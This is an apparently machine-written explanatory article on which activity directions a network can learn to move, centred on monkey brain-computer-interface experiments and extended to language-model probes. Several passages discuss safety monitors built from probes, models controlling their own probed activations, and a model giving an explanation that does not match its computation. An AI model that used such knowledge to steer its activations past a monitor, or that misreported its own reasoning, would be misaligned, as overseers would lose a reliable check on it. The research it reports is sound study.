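# Which activation directions a neural network can learn to steer itself along

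## Activity spaces, readouts and the question of self-steering

In self-steering, a network changes its own internal activity along a chosen direction in response to an instruction, a feedback signal or a reward. The network can be a patch of a monkey's brain or a language model. Researchers measure many units at once, turn the measurements into a score with a fixed formula, and test whether the network can change the score. Neuroscientists have run such experiments since the late 1960s, but comparable work on language models is much more recent.

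A network can easily learn to move some scores computed from its own activity, but finds others very hard to move, even when the reward is the same. The question is what makes some scores easier to move than others. The answer matters to engineers who build devices that paralyzed people control with their brain activity, and to AI developers who use such scores to monitor their models.

### Activity as a point in a space

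Suppose an experimenter records three neurons in motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives voluntary movement, and counts how often each one fires in a brief window. The three counts form an activity vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The point moves as the animal moves. Ninety neurons give a space with ninety axes, and the same arithmetic applies.

A direction in this space is a vector of length one. The direction (1, 0, 0) represents neuron 1 firing more while the others stay the same, and (1, 0, −1)/√2 represents neuron 1 firing more and neuron 3 firing less by the same amount. The projection of an activity vector x onto a direction v is v·x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + v₃x₃, which measures how far along v the activity lies. Changes perpendicular to v don't affect the projection, so many activity vectors have the same projection.

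Real activity does not spread evenly through the space. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, illustrated this with a sketch of three neurons. Neurons 1 and 3 rise and fall together because they share an input, while neurons 1 and 2 move in opposite ways because of an indirect inhibitory connection. Covariance puts a number on such relations. It is the average product of two neurons' deviations from their own means, positive when they rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. These invented figures fit the sketch, with each neuron's own variance on the diagonal:

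| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| Neuron 3 | 4 | −2 | 6 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes such a table, C, and finds the direction along which activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variance, and so on. The variance along a unit vector v is vᵀCv, and the principal components are the eigenvectors of C. Here the first is (1, −1, 1)/√3, with variance 12, the second is (1, 2, 1)/√6, with variance 6, and the last is (1, 0, −1)/√2, with variance 2. The first two account for 18 of the 20 units of variance, or 90%, so a plot of the activity would look like a thick pancake lying along their plane. The pancake is thinnest along the last component, which measures the difference between neurons 1 and 3, because their shared input usually keeps that difference small.

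A readout is a fixed function, usually linear, that turns an activity vector x into a score s = v·x + b, where b is a constant. We assume for now that the network can produce only patterns in the plane. If v is the first principal component, the network can change the score easily. If v is (1, 0, −1)/√2, it cannot change the score. Reading out neuron 1 alone, with v = (1, 0, 0), falls between these cases. The smallest change within the plane that adds one spike to neuron 1 is (1, 0, 1), so neuron 3 must gain a spike too, even if its activity isn't rewarded.

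In general, v has a part inside the plane, v_in, and a part at right angles to it, and only v_in affects the score. To move the score by Δ, the activity must travel a distance of at least Δ/|v_in|, where |v_in| is the length of v_in. This distance grows without limit as v approaches a right angle to the plane.

Whether real networks are confined to such a plane is an empirical question, and the covariance table is not enough to answer it, because it records only what the neurons did during one recording, which may be less than they could do. A direction can show little variance because the circuit cannot produce the pattern or because the task did not require it. Controllability, meaning how far activity moves along a direction for a given amount of input, therefore differs from variance, though the two are often correlated.

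### Estimating the subspace, and what "manifold" means

With real recordings nobody knows the plane in advance. Sadtler and colleagues recorded 85 to 91 units a day in each of two monkeys (a unit being whatever crossed a voltage threshold on one electrode) and estimated the subspace with factor analysis, a relative of PCA. The model treats the activity vector as

x = Λz + μ + ε

where z is a short list of hidden factors, Λ is a matrix of how strongly each factor drives each unit, μ is the mean, and ε is noise private to each unit. The covariance between units then comes entirely from the shared part, ΛΛᵀ. The columns of Λ span a subspace, and this subspace is what Sadtler and colleagues named the intrinsic manifold.

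Factor analysis is preferable to plain PCA because it has a separate noise term, ε. If one neuron fires very erratically and independently of the others, PCA will tilt its first component toward that neuron because that neuron's variance is high. Factor analysis assigns the erratic firing to ε and reserves the manifold for patterns that several neurons share.

Researchers usually choose the number of factors by cross-validation. Sadtler and colleagues fitted models with 2 to 30 factors to three quarters of a day's calibration data, then measured how probable the remaining quarter was under each model. Too few factors miss real structure and too many fit noise, so the probability peaks in between. The peak averaged about 10 factors and ranged from 4 to 16 across days. The team used 10 every day, and on 89% of days that model was within one standard error of the best. They declined to say that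 motor cortex has ten dimensions. More data raised the estimate before it leveled off, and a richer task than moving a cursor to eight targets would probably have revealed more shared patterns.

*Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) partly answers the worry that the subspace describes the task more than the circuit. The team recorded neural activity in monkeys performing several wrist and grasping tasks and used PCA to find a 12-dimensional subspace for each task, which held about 73% of the variance. Projecting the activity from one task onto another task's subspace captured 83% as much variance as projecting it onto its own, although single neurons behaved quite differently from task to task. This is good evidence that the circuit shapes the subspace, at least across movements of the arm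 and hand. About a quarter of the variance lay outside the twelve dimensions, so some normal activity falls outside the manifold.

PCA and factor analysis fit only flat shapes, but a manifold in the mathematical sense only has to look flat close up and may curve overall, like the surface of a globe. Perich and Narain's *A neural manifold view of the brain* uses the term for the possible collective states of a neural population, given its wiring and the behavior at hand, which also allows for curvature. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, an essay on the term's uses and misuses, gives the example of activity that lies on the surface of a bowl. Two numbers are enough to locate a point on the bowl, but PCA and factor analysis would report three dimensions because the curved surface occupies three-dimensional space.

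De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, studied two common ways that neural populations encode information and found that both produce shapes so curved that linear tools would miss them. Brain activity is also not always low-dimensional. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* analyzes visual responses to natural images and puts them in a linear manifold of about 150 dimensions.

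In the learning experiments, though, "intrinsic manifold" nearly always means the flat subspace that the analysis found. This is a reasonable approximation for a linear readout, since computing v_in requires only a flat subspace. But if the analysis underestimates the subspace, some readouts will be misclassified. Sadtler and colleagues suspected this had happened when a few readouts they had classed as outside the manifold proved easy to learn.

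### Decoders and probes

A brain-computer interface puts a readout to work. Electrodes in the cortex pick up spikes, and a program called a decoder converts them, many times a second, into the movement of a cursor on a screen. In the monkey experiment the decoder had the form

velocity now = M₁ × (velocity a moment ago) + M₂ × (activity now)

and the two rows of M₂ pick out two directions in activity space, one for horizontal and one for vertical motion. The animal sees the cursor and gets juice when it reaches a target. In an ordinary arm movement, vast numbers of unrecorded neurons contribute. With an interface, the experimenter records every neuron that directly drives the cursor, knows the formula exactly, and can replace it between one trial and the next. Sadtler and colleagues did so, and their monkeys mostly regained control within a session only when patterns inside the manifold were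 enough to work the new formula.

Language models have an activity vector too. Most are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process each token through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced a way of describing this that has become standard. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

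h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here a_ℓ is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m_ℓ is the output of a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

A linear probe is a readout of this vector, score = v·h + b. To make one, a researcher runs labeled texts, such as honest and deceptive statements, through the model, saves the activations at some layer, and fits v and b so that the score separates the labels. The fitted v seldom has length one, but dividing it by its length gives a direction and only rescales the score. The simplest probe described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages its score over all the tokens of a prompt and flags the prompt if the average is above a set threshold.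 *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies its probe to a longer vector made by joining activations from several layers. A probe used to check a model for safety problems is called a monitor. Safety researchers read activations as well as text because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 correctly but gave an explanation that did not match its computation.

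Because the residual stream is a sum, the probe's score is too. It equals b, plus the projection onto v of the token's starting vector, plus the projection onto v of everything the layers have added up to that point. A model can therefore move the score on a given token only if some component writes a vector that has a nonzero projection onto v. Similarly, in the three-neuron case, no pattern in the plane could move a readout at right angles to it.

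In this field, "steering" often means adding a vector to the residual stream from outside to push a model's behavior one way. In self-steering, the network has to produce the change itself. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of computing directions for outside steering in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and for awareness of high stakes, the method that gave the better detector gave the worse steering vector; for sycophancy the order reversed. So a direction that works well for detecting a concept need not be the best one for producing it, even when an experimenter can write to the activations directly.

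### Three routes to changed activity

A network's activity, h = f(x, W), depends on its input x and its connection strengths W. One way to change h is to change x while keeping W fixed. In the brain, other areas send different commands to motor cortex when a person imagines reaching left instead of right. In a language model, a new instruction in the prompt affects later tokens through attention. A language model has frozen weights when its parameters cannot change, so it can learn only through its input text.

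A second route is to change W, as happens when synapses strengthen or weaken with practice or when training adjusts a model's parameters. This is potentially more powerful, since it can change which patterns the circuit can produce.

The network's output can also come back as input. When a monkey moves its arm, the signals returning from the arm to the cortex change, which is one reason Sadtler and colleagues tracked their animals' hands during the task (they hardly moved). Language models normally work this way, adding each token they produce to the text they process to produce the next. If a model is instructed to raise a score that tracks morality, it can write a sentence about returning a lost wallet, which raises the score much as it would if a person had typed it. Formally this is a change of x, but the network has made the change itself, in text that anyone can read.

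Li and colleagues built their experiments around this distinction, using neurofeedback, in which a subject sees a score computed from its own activity and is asked to move it. They call it explicit control when the model writes its own sentence and implicit control when the sentence comes from a dataset. Under implicit control the words are the same whatever the instruction, so any shift in the score has to come from the earlier context through attention. These shifts were much smaller than those under explicit control.

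In a model, a researcher can block the routes one at a time by freezing the weights and fixing the text. Researchers can't control a monkey's learning as cleanly, because its synapses can change during hours or days of practice. Li and colleagues suggest using drugs that block lasting synaptic change to make the two kinds of experiment more comparable. Without such a test, neuroscientists have to infer the route from how learning proceeds, and the same behavior can fit more than one account. Some modelers attribute the monkeys' fast learning to new inputs reaching an unchanged circuit. In *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, Feulner and Clopath (2021) instead changed the connections inside a simulated motor cortex. Under realistic limits on the error signal, they also found that patterns inside the manifold were easier to learn than those outside it.

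## Rewarding animals and people for changing the firing of chosen neurons

The simplest readout puts all its weight on one neuron, so the score is that neuron's firing rate. Eberhard Fetz's *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969) describes training monkeys to raise such a score through operant conditioning, in which an animal learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward. The monkeys received a food pellet when a neuron in precentral cortex, which includes much of motor cortex, fired at a high rate. They usually also heard or saw a signal that tracked the rate. After several training sessions, they could raise the firing rate of a newly found neuron by 50 to 500 percent.

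Food or feedback might have excited the neuron whatever the monkey did, so Fetz varied the two separately. *Volitional enhancement of firing synchrony and oscillation by neuronal operant conditioning* (Sakurai, Song and colleagues, 2014) reprints a session in which he gave pellets without clicks, a click for every spike without pellets, and both together, with periods of neither for comparison. Fetz and Wyler (1973) report in *Operantly Conditioned Firing Patterns of Epileptic Neurons in the Monkey Motor Cortex* that monkeys in such experiments also learned to lower the firing of neurons whose firing they had learned to raise, and that rewards unconnected to the firing generally had no effect. General excitement about food would not explain either result.

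A small analog circuit decided when to give the reward. Fetz and Finocchio (1971) describe one version in *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*. Each spike sent a voltage pulse to the circuit, which took a weighted sum of its inputs and let the total leak away:

τ dV/dt = −V + a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the input voltages, a₁, a₂ and so on are their weights, and τ is 50 to 100 milliseconds. When V reached a threshold, the monkey got juice and V dropped to zero. A lit meter in front of the monkey showed V. The circuit was therefore a linear readout with a brief memory, and the experimenter set its direction with switches and gain controls. To reward pauses, Fetz and Wyler gave the spikes a negative weight and added artificial pulses with a positive weight, so V reached the threshold only when the neuron stopped firing for a while.

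Reversing the weights could make an easy task hard. Fetz and Wyler tested nine neurons near an epileptic focus in one monkey. Rewarding increases in firing raised the average firing rate of all nine, but rewarding decreases clearly lowered the rate of only two. Of the other seven, six showed no lasting change and one increased. They also rewarded changes in the share of spikes that came in abnormal bursts. In one neuron, this share fell from 83% to 45% when regular firing earned applesauce. Rewarding bursts later in the same session produced no significant change, although the share was 68% and could have risen.

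### Separating activity that normally goes together

Fetz and Finocchio used the same circuit to test whether a neuron's link to a muscle was fixed. In an eight-hour experiment, they studied a neuron that fired before the monkey's biceps contracted, both when the elbow moved and when a cast held the arm still. When juice depended only on the neuron's bursts, the biceps and two wrist muscles contracted as well. They then gave all four recorded muscles negative weights. The weights were small at first, so that a burst with somewhat less muscle activity than usual still earned juice, and grew as the monkey improved. After about 15 minutes, and roughly 100 rewarded attempts and as many unrewarded ones, the neuron was bursting without measurable activity in any of the four muscles. In five more neurons, muscle activity fell by 80 to 100 percent with little or no loss in the bursts.

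The monkey was less successful at contracting its biceps while keeping the neuron quiet. After 25 minutes, the biceps contractions were much stronger than those that had accompanied the neuron's bursts, but the neuron's average activity was only 10 percent lower. By then the monkey had worked for seven hours and earned about 3,000 rewards, so it may have been tired or full.

Monkeys can also control neighboring neurons independently. Fetz's lecture slides at the University of Washington credit Fetz and Baker (1973) with showing this, and *Recruitment and Differential Firing Patterns of Single Units During Conditioning* describes monkeys that raised one neuron's firing rate while lowering that of another on the same electrode. *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980) reports 38 experiments on two monkeys, in which the experimenters rewarded control of one neuron and monitored another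 on the opposite side of the brain. Both neurons' firing changed when the task began, but the unrewarded neuron's firing did not change significantly as the monkey gained control of the rewarded one.

Neurons may be closely connected even if their firing rates can change independently. *Synchrony between cortical neurons during operant conditioning* (1985) examined 125 pairs of neurons and found that 84 of them fired within a millisecond of each other more often than expected by chance. This was true whether or not their rates rose and fell together.

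### Control of single neurons in people

Doctors sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures start, which also lets researchers record single neurons. In *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons*, Cerf and colleagues (2010) found four neurons in each patient that each responded to a different picture, such as one of a particular actor. The patient then saw two of the pictures superimposed, each half visible, and tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it. Every 100 milliseconds, a computer adjusted the mixture according to which neurons were firing more. Patients made the target picture fully visible in 596 of 864 trials (69%), according to *An extension of the localist representation theory*.

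These patients had an obvious strategy, because the experimenters had chosen neurons that responded to familiar things. Christof Koch, one of the researchers, said in Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought* that the instruction to think of one person excited the neurons that responded to that person and suppressed those that responded to the competitor, while leaving most other cells unaffected. The patients had selective control over groups of neurons that the brain already used together.

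Patel, Katz and colleagues (2021) removed this advantage in *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain*. They picked each neuron mainly for its clean signal, usually in the hippocampus or amygdala, and gave participants no advice on how to control it. A square on a screen rose with the neuron's smoothed firing rate, and the participant had to hold it above a line for half a second. Eleven people completed 17 sessions, each with a different neuron. In ten sessions, with seven people, the firing rate rose significantly from trial to trial. The neurons in these sessions started with higher firing rates than those in the other sessions.

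Neighboring neurons seemed mostly unaffected, as 101 of the 116 on the same bundles of wires showed no significant change around the moment of success. In the sessions with learning, the trained neuron also became less correlated with its neighbors, whereas in the other sessions it became more correlated with them. This change in correlation is better evidence of selective control than the difference in firing around success. Every trial lasted until the participant succeeded, so a chance burst of firing could end one, and aligning the recordings to such moments will make the trained neuron stand out even if nobody is controlling it.

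### What the learning needs

An animal rewarded for firing a neuron might be learning a movement that makes the neuron fire. Fetz's monkeys often moved when the rewarded neuron burst, and signals returning to the cortex from the movement could have driven the neuron. Sakurai and colleagues describe supporting evidence from Wyler and others, who disrupted the conditioning by cutting the motor nerve roots and the pyramidal tract, a major pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord. But Sakurai and colleagues note that such cuts can also kill neurons or rearrange circuits. Several studies of intact animals, including the one by Fetz and Finocchio, found conditioning without any specific movement or muscle activity, so movement can help but does not seem to be necessary.

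At least in rodents, this learning seems to require the striatum, a deep structure outside the cortex that is involved in learning from reward. Koralek and colleagues (2012), in *Corticostriatal plasticity is necessary for learning intentional neuroprosthetic skills*, trained rodents to control the pitch of a tone with activity in motor cortex. Mice failed to learn the task if their striatum lacked NMDA receptors, which synapses need for a common form of lasting change. Patel and colleagues note that rhythms in the cortex and striatum also become more closely aligned as rodents learn. They had no electrodes in the striatum, but in their successful sessions the trained neuron's spikes became more closely tied to local rhythms of 10 to 20 cycles per second.

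The mouse result leaves open what changes in the cortex. Plastic synapses in the striatum might help select among commands that the cortex can already carry out, without any rewiring of the cortex. Alternatively, reward might strengthen the inputs to the trained neuron. *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback* (Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass, 2008) analyzes a rule of this kind, in which the relative timing of spikes on the two sides of a synapse marks it for change and a later reward determines how much it changes. A single reward signal broadcast to every synapse could then selectively change the ones that helped. The analysis shows that such learning is possible in principle, but it does not establish that Fetz's monkeys learned this way.

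The results also depend on the brain region. Sakurai and Takahashi rewarded rats when neighboring neurons fired within a few milliseconds of each other, and this synchronous firing increased in the hippocampus but not in motor cortex. Sakurai and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may be more plastic, or that synchrony in motor cortex works on a slower timescale. Engelhard and colleagues' monkeys learned to strengthen a slower rhythm in motor cortex. As they did, neurons across a wider area also fired in time with the rhythm, though more weakly the farther they were from the rewarded site.

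### Old patterns for new purposes

If an animal could learn to control each neuron independently, the designer of a brain-computer interface could assign neurons any function, regardless of what they normally do. Hwang, Bailey and Andersen (2013) tested whether animals have such control in *Volitional Control of Neural Activity Relies on the Natural Motor Repertoire*. They recorded in the parietal reach region, where neurons encode the target of an arm movement. Each neuron fires more for some targets than for others, so each target has its own pattern of firing across the population.

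The monkeys learned to produce patterns that the experimenters had assigned arbitrarily, but all the patterns they produced were ones that the same neurons also produced during ordinary reaches. Neurons that did not affect the reward changed their firing too, as if they were encoding the same reach target as the trained neurons. If the reward requires neuron A to fire fast and neuron B to fire slowly, for example, a monkey can get it by thinking of a reach for which A normally fires fast and B slowly. This is an example of re-aiming, in which different commands enter an unchanged circuit.

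Hwang and colleagues concluded that animals preferentially search the activity patterns that the neural population already produces. Their evidence comes from one brain region where reach targets organize the activity, and it does not rule out new patterns after longer practice or in other regions. It does show that an animal can control a neuron in an apparently arbitrary way using only existing patterns.

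### How one neuron can move within a manifold

It still seems hard to explain how single neurons could be controlled independently if the population's activity is confined to a few dimensions. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* (Kalaska, 2019) describes each neuron's activity as a local window on low-dimensional processes in the whole circuit. On that view, rewarding a subject when one neuron fires more means rewarding any population pattern in which that neuron fires more.

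Take 90 neurons and a flat 10-dimensional manifold, close to the figures Sadtler and colleagues used. Let U be a table with 90 rows and 10 columns, whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one that span the manifold. Let eᵢ be the direction in which only neuron i changes. The part of eᵢ inside the manifold has squared length

pᵢ = ‖Uᵀeᵢ‖²

which is the sum of the squares in row i of U. Each of the ten columns has length one, so all the squares in the table add up to 10. The average of pᵢ over the 90 neurons is therefore 10/90, or 1/9, however the manifold is oriented.

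For a neuron with this average value, the part of eᵢ inside the manifold has length 1/3. Raising the neuron's rate by one spike per second therefore requires the population to move a distance of at least 3, by the rule Δ/|v_in| from the previous section. The smallest change that does this is UUᵀeᵢ/pᵢ. Its squared length is 9, of which the chosen neuron contributes 1 and the other 89 neurons contribute 8. The root mean square change among the other neurons is therefore √(8/89), or about 0.3 spikes per second, typically with some going up and some down.

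So if a monkey raises a typical neuron by 10 spikes per second without leaving the manifold, the others each need to shift by only about 3. An experimenter with one electrode would see none of these shifts. With a few more electrodes, they would be easy to miss among the neurons' ordinary fluctuations, and increases and decreases would tend to cancel in an average. This makes it less surprising that neighboring neurons changed little in Patel and colleagues' study, although manifolds in the hippocampus and amygdala may have a quite different number of dimensions from those in motor cortex. More dimensions would make the side effects even smaller.

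Some neurons' firing is harder to change than others'. Changing the firing of a neuron with pᵢ = 0.01 by one unit would require the population's activity to move 10 units, and a neuron with pᵢ = 0 could not change its firing at all unless the activity left the manifold.

A pattern in the manifold can also raise one neuron while lowering another. Suppose both have pᵢ = 1/9 and their rows in U are at right angles. Raising one by a unit and lowering the other by a unit then takes a movement of √18, or about 4.2. If the rows point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, the distance grows to about 13.4. If the rows are identical, as for neurons 1 and 3 in the three-neuron example, no pattern in the manifold can separate the two neurons. In ten dimensions few pairs will be that closely matched, so a monkey could raise one of two neighboring neurons and lower the other while staying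 within the manifold.

Success in changing one neuron's firing does not show that a subject can control the whole population freely. When activity is confined to a ten-dimensional manifold, the subject can control at most ten of the 90 neurons independently, and setting those ten determines the other 80. The subject also cannot change a typical neuron while holding the other 89 fixed, because 8/9 of the squared length of eᵢ, the direction that changes only neuron i, lies outside the manifold.

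A single neuron is also not an especially demanding test, because a direction chosen at random in the 90-dimensional space has the same share of its squared length inside the manifold on average, 1/9. A harder test needs a readout that combines many neurons, weighted so that the patterns the population already produces can barely change the score.

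## The experiment that separated learnable from unlearnable decoders

Sadtler and colleagues ran this harder test on two rhesus monkeys, J and L. In each session they gave a monkey a decoder it could use well, scrambled the decoder in one of two ways, and let the monkey practice. Earlier studies had found so much learning with brain-computer interfaces that monkeys seemed able to master most, perhaps all, new decoders. The team expected the intrinsic manifold to limit which ones the monkeys could learn.

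### A day in the experiment

Each monkey had a grid of 96 electrodes in the arm area of motor cortex, and most of the electrodes gave usable signals on any one day. The day began with 80 calibration trials, because the experimenters could fit a decoder only to activity recorded while they knew where the monkey wanted the cursor to go. On some days monkey J steered with the previous day's decoder during these trials. On others it only watched the cursor travel to the targets, because the experimenters worried that effects of one day's decoder might carry over to the next. Neither method worked well for monkey L, so it watched 16 trials and then took control gradually. At first the computer removed all sideways motion of the cursor, and it removed less each time the experimenters refitted the decoder.

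Calibration produced roughly 1,400 samples, each a count of every unit's spikes over 45 milliseconds, so the team estimated each day's 10-dimensional manifold from just over a minute of activity.

The monkey then used the resulting decoder, which the team called the intuitive mapping, for 400 trials (monkey J) or 250 (monkey L). On each trial, the cursor appeared at the center of the screen with one of eight targets around it. After 0.3 seconds, the monkey had 7.5 seconds to reach the target and earn juice. If it missed, it had to wait 1.5 seconds. With the intuitive mapping, both monkeys hit nearly every target in about a second.

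The team then switched to the perturbed decoder without a break or signal. Monkey J used it for 600 trials and monkey L for 400. Finally, both monkeys used the intuitive decoder for 200 more trials. The monkeys could not easily predict which kind of change was coming, because the team often alternated the two kinds for monkey J and used a computer to randomize the order for monkey L.

### Two steps, and a place to scramble each

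The decoder gets from about 90 units to a cursor velocity in two steps. It first estimates the ten shared factors from the units, then computes the velocity from the factors. In the notation of the first section, velocity depends on activity through a table M₂, which is now a product:

M₂ = K S β, with β = Λᵀ(ΛΛᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹

β has ten rows and a column for each unit. It gives the best estimate of the factors from the spike counts, using Λ from the factor analysis and Ψ, which holds the variances of the private noise ε. S rescales the factors so they all vary by the same amount. K has two rows and ten columns, and turns the factors into horizontal and vertical velocity. It comes from a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements.

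A within-manifold perturbation shuffles the factors between the two steps, and an outside-manifold perturbation shuffles the units before the first:

- within-manifold: M₂ = K P S β, where P reorders the ten factors
- outside-manifold: M₂ = K S β Q, where Q reorders the units

After a within-manifold perturbation, the decoder still estimates the ten factors correctly, but a factor that used to push the cursor right might now push it up. The monkey already produces the patterns it needs and only has to learn which one to use for which target. After an outside-manifold perturbation, the decoder might treat spikes from unit 5 as if they came from unit 40, so the ten numbers it computes no longer match how the units normally vary together.

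In the three-neuron example, the two factors can be the projections onto the first two principal components, z₁ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)/√3 and z₂ = (x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)/√6. Suppose the cursor moves along a line with velocity z₁. Swapping the factors makes the velocity z₂, whose direction still lies entirely in the plane, so |v_in| is 1. Swapping neurons 2 and 3 instead makes the velocity (x₁ + x₂ − x₃)/√3. Only a third of this direction's squared length lies in the plane, so |v_in| is about 0.58, and activity that stays in the plane must travel about 1.7 times as far to produce the same velocity. The network could avoid the extra distance only if the activity of neurons 1 and 3 diverged, which their shared input usually prevents.

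Being outside the manifold is therefore a matter of degree. A monkey could still move the cursor with its old activity patterns after an outside-manifold perturbation, but usually not quickly and accurately toward all eight targets.

The team chose perturbations so that both kinds of decoder started out difficult but usable. They considered all 3,628,800 ways to order the ten factors. Ninety units can be ordered in more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways, so for monkey J they drew 6 million random reorderings each session, shuffling only the units whose firing changed most during the task (39 on average). For each candidate, they calculated how the monkey's average activity for each target, recorded earlier in the session, would push the cursor. They kept candidates that would push it in a moderately wrong direction, typically 20 to 44 degrees off, at a speed within a set range, and picked one of these arbitrarily.

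### A score for learning

A monkey can improve by hitting more targets or by hitting them sooner. Sadtler and colleagues combined the two into one score. They divided each session into bins of 50 trials, computed the success rate and average time to target in each bin, and rescaled both measures so that they varied by the same amount for that monkey. Each bin then became a point with two coordinates. If b is the point for the intuitive decoder, f the point for the first bin with the perturbed decoder, and c the point for a later bin, the amount of learning is

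L = (c − f)·(b − f) / |b − f|²

A score of 0 means no improvement since the first bin, and 1 means full recovery. The score is a weighted average of the recovery in success rate and speed, with more weight on the one that fell further. If both fell by the same amount, and the monkey regained three quarters of its lost success rate and half of its lost speed, the score would be 0.625.

Each session's score was the score of its best bin. Monkey J's sessions had about twelve bins and monkey L's about eight, so luck alone could produce a score somewhat above zero. This affects both kinds of perturbation, so it cannot explain a difference between them, but it makes a small positive score poor evidence that a monkey learned anything.

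### What the monkeys learned

The team excluded sessions in which the monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the perturbed decoder.

| Monkey | Perturbation | Sessions run | Sessions analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Within-manifold | 30 | 28 |
| J | Outside-manifold | 48 | 39 |
| L | Within-manifold | 16 | 14 |
| L | Outside-manifold | 15 | 15 |

The paper also lists one excluded outside-manifold session for monkey L, so one of the counts in the last row must be off by one. Monkey J had 9 of its 48 outside-manifold sessions excluded, but only 2 of its 30 within-manifold sessions. If it stopped early because the decoder was too hard, excluding those sessions makes outside-manifold decoders look easier than they were.

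Both monkeys learned much more after within-manifold perturbations than after outside-manifold ones. If the two kinds were equally learnable, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million experiments for monkey J and less than once in a thousand for monkey L. The monkeys generally regained good control of the within-manifold decoders but remained impaired with the outside-manifold ones. They never did better with a perturbed decoder than with the intuitive one.

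The result did not depend much on the combined score. Time to target improved significantly more after within-manifold perturbations in both monkeys. Success rate also improved significantly more in monkey J, while in monkey L the difference was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.088).

Sadtler (2014), in *Investigating the Neural Basis of Learning Using Brain-Computer Interfaces*, plots one within-manifold session and one outside-manifold session. In the within-manifold session, success drops when the decoder changes, then climbs back while the time to target falls. Neither measure recovers in the outside-manifold session. The two sessions come from different monkeys (J and L, respectively), so the comparison across all of each monkey's sessions is better evidence.

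That comparison also shows that the kind of perturbation did not settle every case, since scores varied widely within both kinds.

The experimenters then restored the intuitive decoder, which gave a second test of learning. A monkey that has learned a new decoder sends commands suited to it, so it should briefly do worse when the old one comes back, much as people misreach for a moment after taking off glasses that shift their view. Performance dipped briefly after within-manifold perturbations but not after outside-manifold ones, which suggests that the monkeys had learned little of the outside-manifold decoders. This difference was clear in monkey J but only a trend in monkey L.

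The monkeys also got no better at learning either kind of scrambled decoder over the course of the study, which tested monkey J on 58 days and monkey L on 30, with a new scrambling in each session. If they had only needed time to get used to scrambled decoders, they would have improved. The gap in learning between the two kinds was there from the earliest sessions.

### Other reasons the decoders might have differed

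Shuffling 90 units is a different operation from shuffling ten factors, so the two kinds of decoder could have differed in ways unrelated to the manifold. The team checked five of these possible differences.

The outside-manifold decoders were not noticeably harder at the start, since performance fell by similar amounts when the team introduced either kind.

They might also have been further from the intuitive decoder and so harder to find. The two rows of M₂ span a plane in activity space, and the angle between the old plane and the new one measures how far the decoder moved. In Sadtler and colleagues' sessions, the average angles were about 40 to 80 degrees and did not differ significantly between the two kinds of decoder.

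A subtler possibility is that individual neurons had to change more. Each neuron in motor cortex tends to fire most for one direction of movement, its preferred direction, and learning a new decoder can shift it. To estimate the shift that each decoder required, the team looked for the activity that would restore the cursor's old velocity with the least change in firing. If M is the old M₂, M′ the new one and u the old activity for some target, the new decoder misses the old velocity by (M − M′)u, and the smallest change in activity that makes up the shortfall gives

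u′ = u + M′ᵀ(M′M′ᵀ)⁻¹(M − M′)u

They then calculated each neuron's preferred direction from u and from u′ and averaged the differences. The required shifts were similar for the two kinds of decoder and did not predict how much the monkeys learned within either kind. This is the most informative of the controls because the calculation ignores the manifold and lets each neuron change independently of the others. The monkeys succeeded far more often with the within-manifold decoders even though both kinds required similar shifts, so the difficulty of the outside-manifold decoders must concern how neurons change together.

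A difference in search size confounded the comparison for monkey J. Its within-manifold decoders varied in only ten dimensions of activity space, while its outside-manifold decoders varied in as many dimensions as there were shuffled units, 39 on average. For monkey L, the team put the most strongly modulated units into ten groups of equal size and shuffled whole groups, which gave the same 3,628,800 possibilities as shuffling ten factors. Monkey L still learned the within-manifold decoders better than the outside-manifold ones.

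Finally, the monkeys might have moved their arms to control one kind of decoder, but their hands hardly moved with either.

None of the measured differences in initial difficulty, angle or tuning was statistically significant (the lowest p-value was 0.11). Monkey L had only 14 or 15 sessions of each kind, so a modest difference there could have gone undetected. But differences of this kind would have to explain a large gap in learning in both animals.

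### What the study leaves open

The team used ten dimensions even on days when another number fitted better, but they argue that a wrong number would have narrowed the gap in learning between the two kinds of decoder. Too many dimensions would lower the average learning for within-manifold decoders, because some decoders classed that way would really need new patterns, while too few would raise the outside-manifold average by including decoders that work with existing patterns. This is a convincing argument that the gap exists, but it also means that the experiment cannot show exactly where the boundary lies. The first few dimensions held most of the shared variance, and the team did not repeat the experiment with manifolds of other sizes.

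The recorded units are also a tiny sample of the neurons in motor cortex, and the signal on one electrode can mix spikes from several neurons. Whether a decoder lies inside the manifold depends on how these particular units vary together. A different set of electrodes in the same circuit would have given a different manifold, perhaps with more dimensions.

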